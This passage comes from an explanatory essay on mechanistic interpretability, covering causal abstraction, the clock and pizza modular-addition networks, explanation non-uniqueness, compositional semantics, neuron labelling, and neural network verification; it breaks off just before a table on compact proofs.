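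Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own group of neurons. Distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, therefore rotates the activations into new coordinates before each swap and rotates them back afterwards. It learns the rotation by searching for one that makes the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used it on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, after training it to add three numbers, x, y and z, each between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the total. Between those layers they found no clean step from three numbers to two. Every partial sum fitted some swaps and failed others, though x + y fitted better than x + z or y + z, probably because GPT-2 processes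 text from left to right and has no access to z while processing y. They infer that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and they propose combined algorithms whose intermediate variables depend on the input.

One hypothesis did score perfectly at every layer, but its only intermediate variable was the total x + y + z, so it did not specify how the network computed that total. A high score is more informative when the hypothesized algorithm has more structure that could have turned out wrong.

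### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, meaning that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the real ones for inputs from some chosen distribution. If a network doubles a number by adding it to itself, the explanation `2 * x` is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

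Interchange intervention accuracy can measure either a network's outputs or its steps, depending on the inputs. If the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy on outputs. If they differ, the score tests the steps, though only through their effect on the output.

### The argument from untested inputs

Matching the steps is much more work than matching the outputs. The main argument for doing it runs as follows:

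1. We need to predict what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tested.
2. Tests reveal the network's function only at the inputs tested.
3. The network's mechanism fixes its output on all the others.
4. We can find the mechanism.

If all four premises are true, finding the mechanism is a way to make the predictions we need.

Whether we need such predictions depends on the network. One that adds two numbers modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can try them all. But a chatbot receives text every day that nobody has written before. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the central task of interpretability is to explain how a network uses regularities in its training data to deal with data it has not seen.

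Tests only sample the function, but a sample can still be used to estimate how often the model fails. If a model passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is probably below one in a thousand. This estimate doesn't show which inputs cause failures, and it doesn't carry over to other kinds of input or to inputs chosen by an attacker.

The complete mechanism does fix the rest, because the same weights and input always produce the same activations, leaving aside deliberate randomness. But interpretability researchers find a simplified algorithm rather than the complete mechanism, and they check it on a sample of inputs. Even the definition of explanatory faithfulness is relative to a distribution of inputs. Suppose a network adds x and y first when the numbers are small, but uses a different method above 1,000. Swaps between small numbers would never reveal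 this. So the argument must also assume that the network uses the same mechanism outside the range researchers have checked. The behaviour of GPT-2 small on numbers up to 10 is a reason not to assume this.

The remaining claim is that we can find the mechanism, but people may be unable to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the principle of explanatory optimism. Its weaker form holds that people can understand most of what matters to the behaviour of systems like these. They consider some version of the principle a precondition for the field, and acknowledge that they don't argue for it.

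They argue that there is something definite to find. If a network predicts new data very well, they say, it would be a miracle if its internal structure did not roughly match structure in the world. The same goes for a researcher's explanation that predicts the activations at layer after layer but is far from the network's own procedure. They conclude that the ideal explanation of a network is unique. I don't think uniqueness follows. Two different explanations might both predict the activations well, in which case neither one's success would be a miracle and we would still have to choose between them.

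### What a complete table of outputs leaves out

Another objection, to the argument as a whole, is that anyone who had the complete function, as a table of every input and its output, could predict all of the network's behaviour without knowing the steps. On this view, the steps are only a compact substitute for a table too large to survey, and a researcher with unlimited computing power would have no interest in them.

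This is correct for a user who can only supply inputs and read outputs. But developers also edit networks, retrain them and intervene in their runs, and two networks that previously gave identical outputs can respond differently to any of these changes. Deleting a component may ruin one network and leave the other unharmed. Retraining can also make their outputs diverge, because each adjustment depends on the current weights as well as the current outputs.

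The objector can reply by adding a column to the table for every possible edit. The result is still a function, but filling in the new columns requires knowing how the network gets its answers, so the dispute is now about which edits should count. If every edit counts, almost no two networks are the same. Even two copies of one network, with their neurons in a different order, will respond differently when someone switches off neuron 5.

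### The clock and the pizza

Networks that do modular addition are an example. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and found two different procedures. Both start by placing the two numbers on a circle, but they combine the resulting points differently. The difference is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°.

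| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place 10 and 3 on the circle | 300° and 90° | 300° and 90° |
| Combine them | add the angles: 390°, which is 30° | take the midpoint of the two points: it lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way out from the centre |
| Read off the answer | 30° is 1 o'clock | double the angle: 30° is 1 o'clock |

The clock procedure has to multiply coordinates, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The pizza procedure takes a midpoint, which needs only addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) treats this as the essential difference between the two. Attention lets a network multiply, so networks with a working attention mechanism can learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant.

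The pizza has a weakness. If two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, like 10 and 4, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the two sums differ. The formulas show the same thing. A network gives each candidate answer c a score and outputs the one with the highest. With w = 2πk/59, where k is the number of steps around the circle from one number to the next, the scores for inputs a and b are

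clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The pizza score has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, so it shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

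If a network of each kind adds correctly, an observer who sees only their answers can't tell them apart, even with the complete table of 3,481 sums. Zhong and colleagues edited the networks' representation of their inputs to keep only the three main circles. The clock network still got every sum right, while the pizza network fell to 91.4%. With only one circle, the pizza network got 32.8% right overall and failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Someone who knew the mechanism could have named the sums that would fail before anyone made the edit, which is the sort of prediction we should expect to be possible if the argument from untested inputs is right.

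Even an observer who just sees the scores as well as the answers can tell the networks apart, because the pizza network's score for the correct sum varies with a − b. Retraining should also separate them. Zhong and colleagues measured how a small change to the representation of a or of b would alter the score. The two effects had a similarity of 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. Training follows gradients of this kind, so it would push the two networks in different directions.

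*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the pizza algorithm's angle-doubling step by brute force. They ran that layer on every possible input and checked that it produced the doubled angle, without working out how. Their account of the algorithm is therefore less operational than it looks, because it describes that step only as a function. This illustrates Plotkin's point about step size, that every account of steps eventually reaches a level where it records only what a step does.

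Whether the clock and the pizza count as two algorithms also depends on the choice of level. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one algorithm, which they model on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both sets.

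The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, but 59 is prime, so McCracken and colleagues use a looser version of it. They propose that each neuron responds to a band of answers that lie close together on its circle. Different circles put different numbers next to each other, so the bands overlap in different ways, and the correct answer is the one that scores well on all the circles. They prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it grew at that rate when they trained clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks with no attention. They compare these networks to two programs that explore a maze by the same strategy but store their lists differently.

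The failure of an earlier proposal is a reason for caution. It gave a single algorithm for both modular addition and the composition of permutations, but other researchers took apart the permutation networks and found something else. Still, the newer result doesn't conflict with the older finding of two procedures, because it describes the computation in larger steps. The distinction between clock and pizza is needed to understand what happens after removing a circle, but the shared algorithm may be more useful for judging whether a discovery about one network will hold in the next.

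### Too many algorithms for one network

Clock and pizza are different algorithms in different networks. It is more troubling if many algorithms fit a single network equally well, because then the network may not have a unique mechanism.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such an algorithm in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, and then whether only the second is.

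Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, then works out what its neurons compute. The tiny XOR network contained 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Each could be consistently read as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of over 45,000 readings. In the second strategy, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where swaps have the effects it predicts. They tested only two algorithms this way, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

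The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

These are toy networks, and the counts are not all equally worrying. The 45,000 readings only had to be consistent with the activations in ordinary runs, and many might fail a test with swaps. The 159 placements passed that test, but each correctly predicts the effects of its own swaps, so they may all be true descriptions of the same network. A network can also run several procedures side by side, as Zhong and colleagues found in some of theirs. The result still shows that one perfect match is not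 enough to identify the network's algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response: stop asking for a unique explanation and require only that an explanation let us predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different quantities and make the same predictions. The pragmatic response seems right to me for many purposes. But one successful explanation is weak evidence that a model is *not* doing something, such as deceiving its users, if a rival explanation might fit just as well. Other responses add requirements, such as preferring explanations that compress the network's behaviour or setting axioms that every valid interpretation must satisfy.

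### Maps that fit anything

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved the more drastic result that if we allow any reversible map of the activations, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, with perfect agreement on every interchange intervention. Distributed alignment search looks for a variable after rotating the activations. A rotation is a very limited kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit.

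The theorem makes further assumptions, which the paper describes as mild. There must be no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, as with text. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input and be able to produce any output given suitable activations. The network must also be large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order.

Complicated maps cause a problem here. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and then pick whatever activations make the network give the required output. The algorithm is then running in the map, and the network only turns the chosen activations into the output.

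The experiments went further than the theorem by fitting an algorithm to networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" with the right name, and the algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, it fitted models with random weights with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though less well. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, flexible maps reached over 80% on random networks. One algorithm for that task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it.

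So without a limit on the map, we find whatever we look for, and a perfect score means nothing. One possible limit is to allow only rotations. In the 410-million-weight model, rotations came close to a perfect fit only once the model had learned the task, which is how a useful test should behave. But this limit relies on the hypothesis that networks store information along straight directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is stored in other ways, and rotations may miss it.

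Another reply is to consider how complicated the map has to be. An eight-layer map fitted the largest model at every stage of training, whereas maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later. Training therefore did change something, and the simplest map that works is evidence of it. But nobody has a principled way to trade a simpler map against a better fit. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier and never settled it.

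Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves only that a map exists, and that this map might fit the inputs used to build it but fail on new ones. The maps in the experiments, however, scored highly on examples held back from training, so testing on held-out sentences of the same kind is not enough to rule them out.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva compare whole families of networks instead of matching one network with one algorithm, because many circuits fit many algorithms, as Méloux and colleagues showed. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They also accept that if every map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm and the comparison is uninformative, so equivalence is always relative to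 a chosen class of maps and level of detail.

This leads to a test that doesn't require knowing either network's algorithm. The researcher makes variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour under study, so the variants should still use the original's algorithm. The researcher then checks whether a network's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other network's, where "close" means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 0 if the network's own variant is closer every time, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means this measure can't distinguish the two networks.

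Sun and Toneva first tested the measure on networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, built each into a network by hand, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure therefore detects broad families of algorithms as well as exact matches, although networks built from known designs are an easier case than networks that learned their own algorithms.

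They then compared how trained language models complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had examined the models' internals and found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the Pythia models scored closer than expected to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

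If this holds up, a researcher could study a small model and apply the findings to a large one. By this test, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights is equivalent on this task to one with 160 million. The test could also help the company that replaces a model with a cheaper one and wants to know whether its safety monitor will still work, because a monitor that reads activations depends on the kind of similarity the test measures. But to make the variants, someone must already know which components matter for the behaviour, and for the language models that knowledge came from the earlier, laborious work. And like Milner's grouping of PCF terms by behaviour, the test can group networks that share an algorithm but can't identify the algorithm.

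## Meaning as function: what a network and its parts compute

On the denotational reading, a network means the function from its inputs to its outputs, and each part means the function it contributes. For a network of three layers that run one after another,

⟦network⟧ = ⟦layer 3⟧ ∘ ⟦layer 2⟧ ∘ ⟦layer 1⟧

where g ∘ f means "apply f, then apply g to the result". For the whole network, an explanation in these terms only has to be behaviourally faithful. The hard part is writing the function down. If the inputs are real numbers, a table would be infinitely long, and a list of the weights would be exact but no easier to understand than the network.

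### Exact denotations for small networks

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two cases, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) turns such a network into a typed affine decision structure, which works like a flow chart. Each branch point tests which side of a boundary the input lies on, and each endpoint holds an affine function.

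Their running example is a continuous version of XOR, with inputs x and y anywhere between 0 and 1. The task fixes the output only at the four corners of this square, so infinitely many functions solve it. The simplest is |x − y|, and a network with two ReLU neurons can compute it:

A(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

To get the decision structure, we run the network on the symbols x and y instead of on numbers, and branch wherever a neuron could go either way. The first neuron is on when x > y. On that branch y − x is negative, so the second neuron is off and the output is x − y. On the other branch the first neuron is off and the second passes on y − x. Two neurons could in principle give four combinations, but the first answer already settles the second question, so we can delete it:

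if x > y then x − y, else y − x

Now take a network with three neurons:

B(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(y)

To check whether A and B have the same denotation, we can subtract one decision structure from the other. Schlüter and colleagues show how to do this by attaching a copy of the second structure to every endpoint of the first and subtracting the affine functions. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so B gives 2(x − y) − x + y = x − y when x > y, and y − x otherwise. The difference between A and B is 0 everywhere on the square, but not if we allow negative inputs. At x = −1 and y = 0, for example, A gives 1 and B gives 0. The difference structure shows exactly which inputs make A and B disagree, and we can use a similar check to find whether two networks ever differ by more than some tolerance ε.

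This is far stronger than testing a set of inputs, because it answers the question for infinitely many inputs at once. It is possible because a network with finitely many ReLU neurons has finitely many on-off patterns. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so 30 neurons could already give more than a billion. In the worst case, the computation needed to build and compare the structures grows exponentially with the size of the network, and Schlüter and colleagues need extra measures to make the method scale even to recognising handwritten digits. The structures also have no standard form, so two that look different can represent the same function, and one has to compute their difference to find out whether they do. The method can't handle language models, both because of their size and because attention multiplies activations together, so the result is no longer piecewise affine.

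The simplified flow charts for A and B on the square are identical and show no neurons. This is what we want if we only need to know whether one network can replace the other. But to understand what a network's parts contribute, we have to keep some of its structure.

### Wiring diagrams and the functions in the boxes

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* uses category theory to do this, though we can follow the main steps without it.

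The syntax of a network is a wiring diagram in which boxes stand for components and wires for the numbers that pass between them. The diagram shows only how the components are connected. The semantics assigns each box f a function ⟦f⟧, typically a matrix of learned weights. Composing these functions along the wires gives the function of the whole network.

An interpretation then adds two maps into terms that people understand. I_S explains a box by its place in the structure, and I_C explains a function by its behaviour. The two have to agree on every box:

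I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

Suppose an analyst calls a box "the animal detector" because of its position in the diagram. If the box's function responds to colour and ignores animals, the explanation based on position disagrees with the one based on function, and the analyst must drop the label. The condition also requires boxes with the same function to have the same explanation, because the right-hand side depends only on ⟦f⟧. Taken strictly, this applies to whole diagrams too, so two networks that compute the same function must share an explanation. Any difference in how they work can appear only in the diagrams from which we derive that explanation.

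Labels can satisfy this condition and still be useless, as "a mathematical function" is, because it is true of every box. The framework therefore also requires that someone could reconstruct each box's function from its label, to within a tolerance ε. If every reconstruction is exact, together they give the right function for the whole. With a tolerance, small errors can grow. For example, if one box is off by 0.01 and the next multiplies by 100, the output is off by 1.

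The components that an architecture supplies may not be the ones worth labelling. Refinement replaces the diagram with a new one whose boxes have their own functions, while keeping the function of the whole the same. Many diagrams can compute the same function, so the framework chooses between them by description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down. Part of this length, called representation, describes the diagram and the functions in its boxes, and the rest, called interpretation, connects those functions to human concepts. A refinement is compressive if it does not increase the length of the representation.

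The paper uses the example of a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. The paper counts 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each weight.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour boxes, partly shared input | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour boxes, separate inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

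In the middle diagram, one box condenses 32 of the features into four numbers and sends them to both the animal box and the colour box. The colour box also takes the other 32 features directly. The last diagram cuts the wire that carries the four numbers to the colour box. This leaves the function unchanged only if the colour box gave those numbers no weight. In that case, the shorter diagram also makes it easier to see that the network's colour scores don't depend on the first 32 features.

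Some of the framework consists of theorems. The number of bits needed for representation plus the number needed for interpretation is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. A compressive refinement avoids raising this sum exactly when it saves at least as many bits on representation as it adds to interpretation, which follows almost directly from the definition of the sum. The paper also proves that compression never raises the sum if the code is chosen so that networks with shorter codes are always at least as easy to interpret, but this condition assumes most of what we would like to know.

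The claim that compact descriptions of real networks tend to be understandable rests on the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* labels a conjecture. The paper's theorems don't rely on it. The paper also uses an existing theorem that deep networks of manageable size can approximate any efficiently computable function by breaking it into many small pieces, each depending on only a few variables. This makes it more reasonable to search for small parts, but it doesn't show that a trained network uses such pieces or how to find them.

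Not all uses of refinement meet its strict definition, which requires the rewritten version of each original box to have the same function as that box. Some existing methods do replace components one at a time, but they miss patterns that span several components. Attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an output, require only that the whole network's output stay about the same, so the original components need not correspond to anything in the new diagram.

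### A denotation for training

Both approaches take the weights as fixed. Hornischer, in *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation*, proposes a semantics that covers training as well. The training rule takes the place of the program text. The state consists of the current weights w and the sequence d of training batches still to come, and one step of training is

T(w, d) = (w′, d′)

where w′ is the weights after an update on the first batch, and d′ is the sequence with that batch removed.

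Hornischer builds the denotation of T from finite observations, such as whether the network, with its present weights, classifies a particular image correctly. In a simplified example with two images, the answers sort all possible states into four groups, and for each group we can record where one training step may lead. The record is crude at first, since some states in "neither image right" may move to "first image right" while others stay where they are. More observations split the groups and make the record more precise. The denotation ⟦T⟧ is the limit of these approximations, a continuous function in Scott's sense.

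The translation from systems to denotations restricts to an equivalence between two classes of mathematical structure, which Hornischer says can be regarded as a form of full abstraction. *Universal Analog Computation* (Hornischer 2025) proves such an equivalence for systems that can have several next states. Training is one of these systems if the state doesn't include the choice of batch.

The theory requires that yes-or-no observations can separate any two states. Continuously varying weights don't meet this condition as they stand, but the weights a computer stores do, because limited precision allows only finitely many settings.

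Unlike an ordinary input-output function, this semantics can distinguish two settings of the weights that give the same outputs now but diverge after more training, because some later observation will differ between them. The proposal is still abstract for interpretability, though. It shows that a suitable mathematical object exists, but someone would still have to find a readable description of that object for an actual training run.

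### What a single neuron contributes

In a language model, each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A neuron in one of the model's MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, computes an activation a(x) from what it reads, x, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector w to the stream:

⟦neuron⟧(x) = a(x) · w

Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the texts on which its activation is highest and asking a language model what the texts have in common. This label describes *a* but leaves out *w*, so it covers only half of the neuron's denotation.

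Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work published by Anthropic, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix software with scripture. Judged by its output, it does one thing. The automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. (The sign of the activation matters too. This neuron has its effect when a is negative, so it adds the reverse of its vector.)

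Researchers moved away from single neurons partly because neurons fire on unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because researchers steer models in much the same way, by adding vectors to the stream.

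The same problem affects the features that sparse autoencoders learn. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is an accurate label by itself, because the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

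They compared the usual input-based labels with two kinds of output-based label. The first method multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix the model uses to score possible next words, and takes the words with the highest and lowest scores. The second runs the model on random text with the feature turned up, and takes the words whose scores change most. In both methods, a language model then turns the list of words into a description.

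A label had to pass two tests. For the input test, a language model used the label to write some sentences that should activate the feature and some that should not. The label passed if the first set activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, then did the same for each of two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three outputs matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

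Input-based labels generally did better on the first test and output-based labels on the second, often by wide margins. For one set of features in the model Gemma-2, input-based labels passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the two output-based methods. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. These scores are modest, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. The output test also holds a feature at a high value throughout a text, which may put the model in states it would never reach on its own.

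They then compared the input-based and output-based labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

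Input-based labelling does not work for "dead" features, which never activate on the texts that researchers have collected. In some of the autoencoders, up to 29% of features were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based methods to guess inputs that would activate 1,850 of them, and succeeded for 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. A single word or word fragment was usually enough to activate the feature. Because these methods describe features through the model's vocabulary, they may do badly on a feature that tracks, for example, position in a sentence.

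Reading a vector as a list of words also ignores what later layers do with it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) therefore traces both the earlier neurons that drive a neuron and the later ones that use its output. It treats this computational role as primary and the similarity of the activating texts as secondary. In the Qwen model studied, most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given the paper's description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as the features of sparse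 autoencoders. If these findings extend to other models, a compositional semantics could use neurons as its basic parts, without needing a second network to supply them.

### The same function by different workings

The clock and pizza networks can give the same answer to every sum but compute it differently. An account that records only the function leaves out this difference. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* notes, for example, that methods such as saliency maps, which show which parts of an input most affected an output, give the same explanation for two models that implement the same function by different mechanisms.

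Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, argues that a component's function likewise does not fix its role in a computation, because the role also depends on what produces its inputs and what uses its outputs. For example, a step in a data pipeline that passes on a table unchanged has the same function whatever came before it. But an earlier step may have erased a distinction that the later analysis needs, or kept it in a form that the analysis cannot use.

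Rosario Freytes proves a version of this for components of language models. One kind of component reads a single position in the text, while attention can read across positions. The two can pick up the same distinctions if earlier processing puts all the information in one position, but only attention can pick up all of them if the information is spread over two, even though no information has been lost. A compositional semantics can handle this case by recording a component's role in the wiring diagram. That does not help with two whole networks if we compare only the function each one computes.

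Gottlob Frege faced the same problem with ordinary expressions in *On Sense and Reference* (1892). In his example, lines a, b and c each join a corner of a triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side, and all three cross at one point. "The point where a and b meet" and "the point where b and c meet" therefore refer to the same point, but it takes some geometry to discover this. Frege answered that an expression has two kinds of meaning. Its reference is the thing it picks out, and its sense is the way it picks that thing out.

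The logician Yiannis Moschovakis formalized this in *Sense and Denotation as Algorithm and Value* (1994). He proposed that the sense of an expression is an algorithm and its denotation is the value the algorithm computes. On this view, the sense determines the denotation, but expressions with different senses can have the same denotation, as `x + x` and `2 * x` do. So can the clock and the pizza. A network can therefore have both kinds of meaning, with its algorithm as sense and its function as denotation, and we don't have to decide which is the real one.

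Frege also noticed that some contexts are sensitive to sense. Someone can believe that a and b meet at a certain point without believing that b and c meet there, so swapping one description for the other can turn a true report of that person's beliefs into a false one. For networks, the sense-sensitive contexts are edits and retraining, which can affect a clock network and a pizza network differently even though both give the same sums.

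One weakness of the analogy is that a network has weights but no agreed grammar. Moschovakis starts from a formal language, whose grammar and basic operations are given, so fixed rules can extract the algorithm from an expression. In their XOR experiments, by contrast, Méloux and colleagues found many algorithms that fit one small network. So two researchers could agree completely on a network's denotation and still disagree about its sense.

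This becomes a practical problem in refinement. A new diagram that preserves only the whole network's function has the right denotation, but it may describe a different way of computing that function than the original network uses.

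## Meaning as guaranteed properties: what can be proved of a network

On the axiomatic reading, we understand a network to the extent that we can prove statements of the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". Each statement is a Hoare triple {A} N {B}, with a network N in place of the program. As an example, we can make a small classifier out of the two-neuron network for continuous XOR. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1, computes

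D(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

and labels the pair "different" if the result is above 0.5 and "same" otherwise. Here is one triple about it:

{x ≥ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.2} D {the label is "different"}

This covers infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't describe the neurons or fix the label of any other pair.

### Calculating with sets instead of numbers

Nobody can run D on every pair that meets the precondition. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to analyse programs, gets around this by replacing exact values with sets or symbols that are easier to calculate with. An abstraction map α turns a set of exact values into an abstract value. A concretization map γ turns an abstract value back into the set of all exact values it could stand for. If the abstract values are intervals, α({1, 3, 4}) is [1, 4], and γ([1, 4]) contains every number from 1 to 4, including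 2, which wasn't in the original set. The analysis may add possibilities in this way, but it must never lose any. In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), the condition that ties the two maps together is

α(c) ≤ a exactly when c ≤ γ(a)

where c is a set of exact values, a is an abstract value, and ≤ means "is contained in".

We then need a version of each layer that works on abstract values and never omits a possible result. Chaining these versions gives an abstract network N♯. For any set of inputs X, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains,

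N(X) ⊆ γ(N♯(α(X)))

so every real output lies within the abstract answer. In our example, x is in [0.8, 1] and y is in [0, 0.2]. Then x − y is in [0.6, 1], and the first neuron passes it on unchanged. Since y − x is in [−1, −0.6], the second neuron outputs 0. The sum is in [0.6, 1], which is above 0.5, and that proves the triple.

The method never proves anything false, but it fails to prove some true properties. For example, if x and y are both in [0, 1], D never exceeds 1, but the method gives each neuron's output the interval [0, 1] and their sum the interval [0, 2], because intervals don't record that the two neurons are never on together. We can fix this by using shapes that record relations between variables, such as polyhedra, or by treating x > y and x ≤ y as separate cases, as the decision structure for this network does. Separating the cases gives the correct limit of 1.

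Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition, most recently reported in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a precondition, a postcondition, a network and a time limit. A typical precondition is that every pixel is within ε of its value in a given picture of a 7, and the postcondition is that the label is 7. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, pushes linear bounds through the layers and splits into cases where the bounds are too loose. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. One difficulty is that many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary may violate the property on one implementation and satisfy it on another.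 Computer arithmetic caused a similar problem on Hoare's toy machine, where overflow broke a guarantee about doubling.

### Judging an explanation by the proof it allows

These verifiers can be used without knowing what algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing it would help. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. For each network, they tried to prove that it is right on at least a fraction b of all inputs.

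Anyone can prove a bound on the network's accuracy without understanding the network, by running it on all 16.8 million sequences. Gross and colleagues proposed that a good explanation should allow a much shorter proof of a bound that is still close to the true accuracy. We can therefore grade an explanation by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

In these networks, attention gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number goes up by 1, and the network copies the numbers with the most weight. In 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets slightly more weight than the three 39s together. The table gives averages for three proofs, each using more of this explanation than the last.

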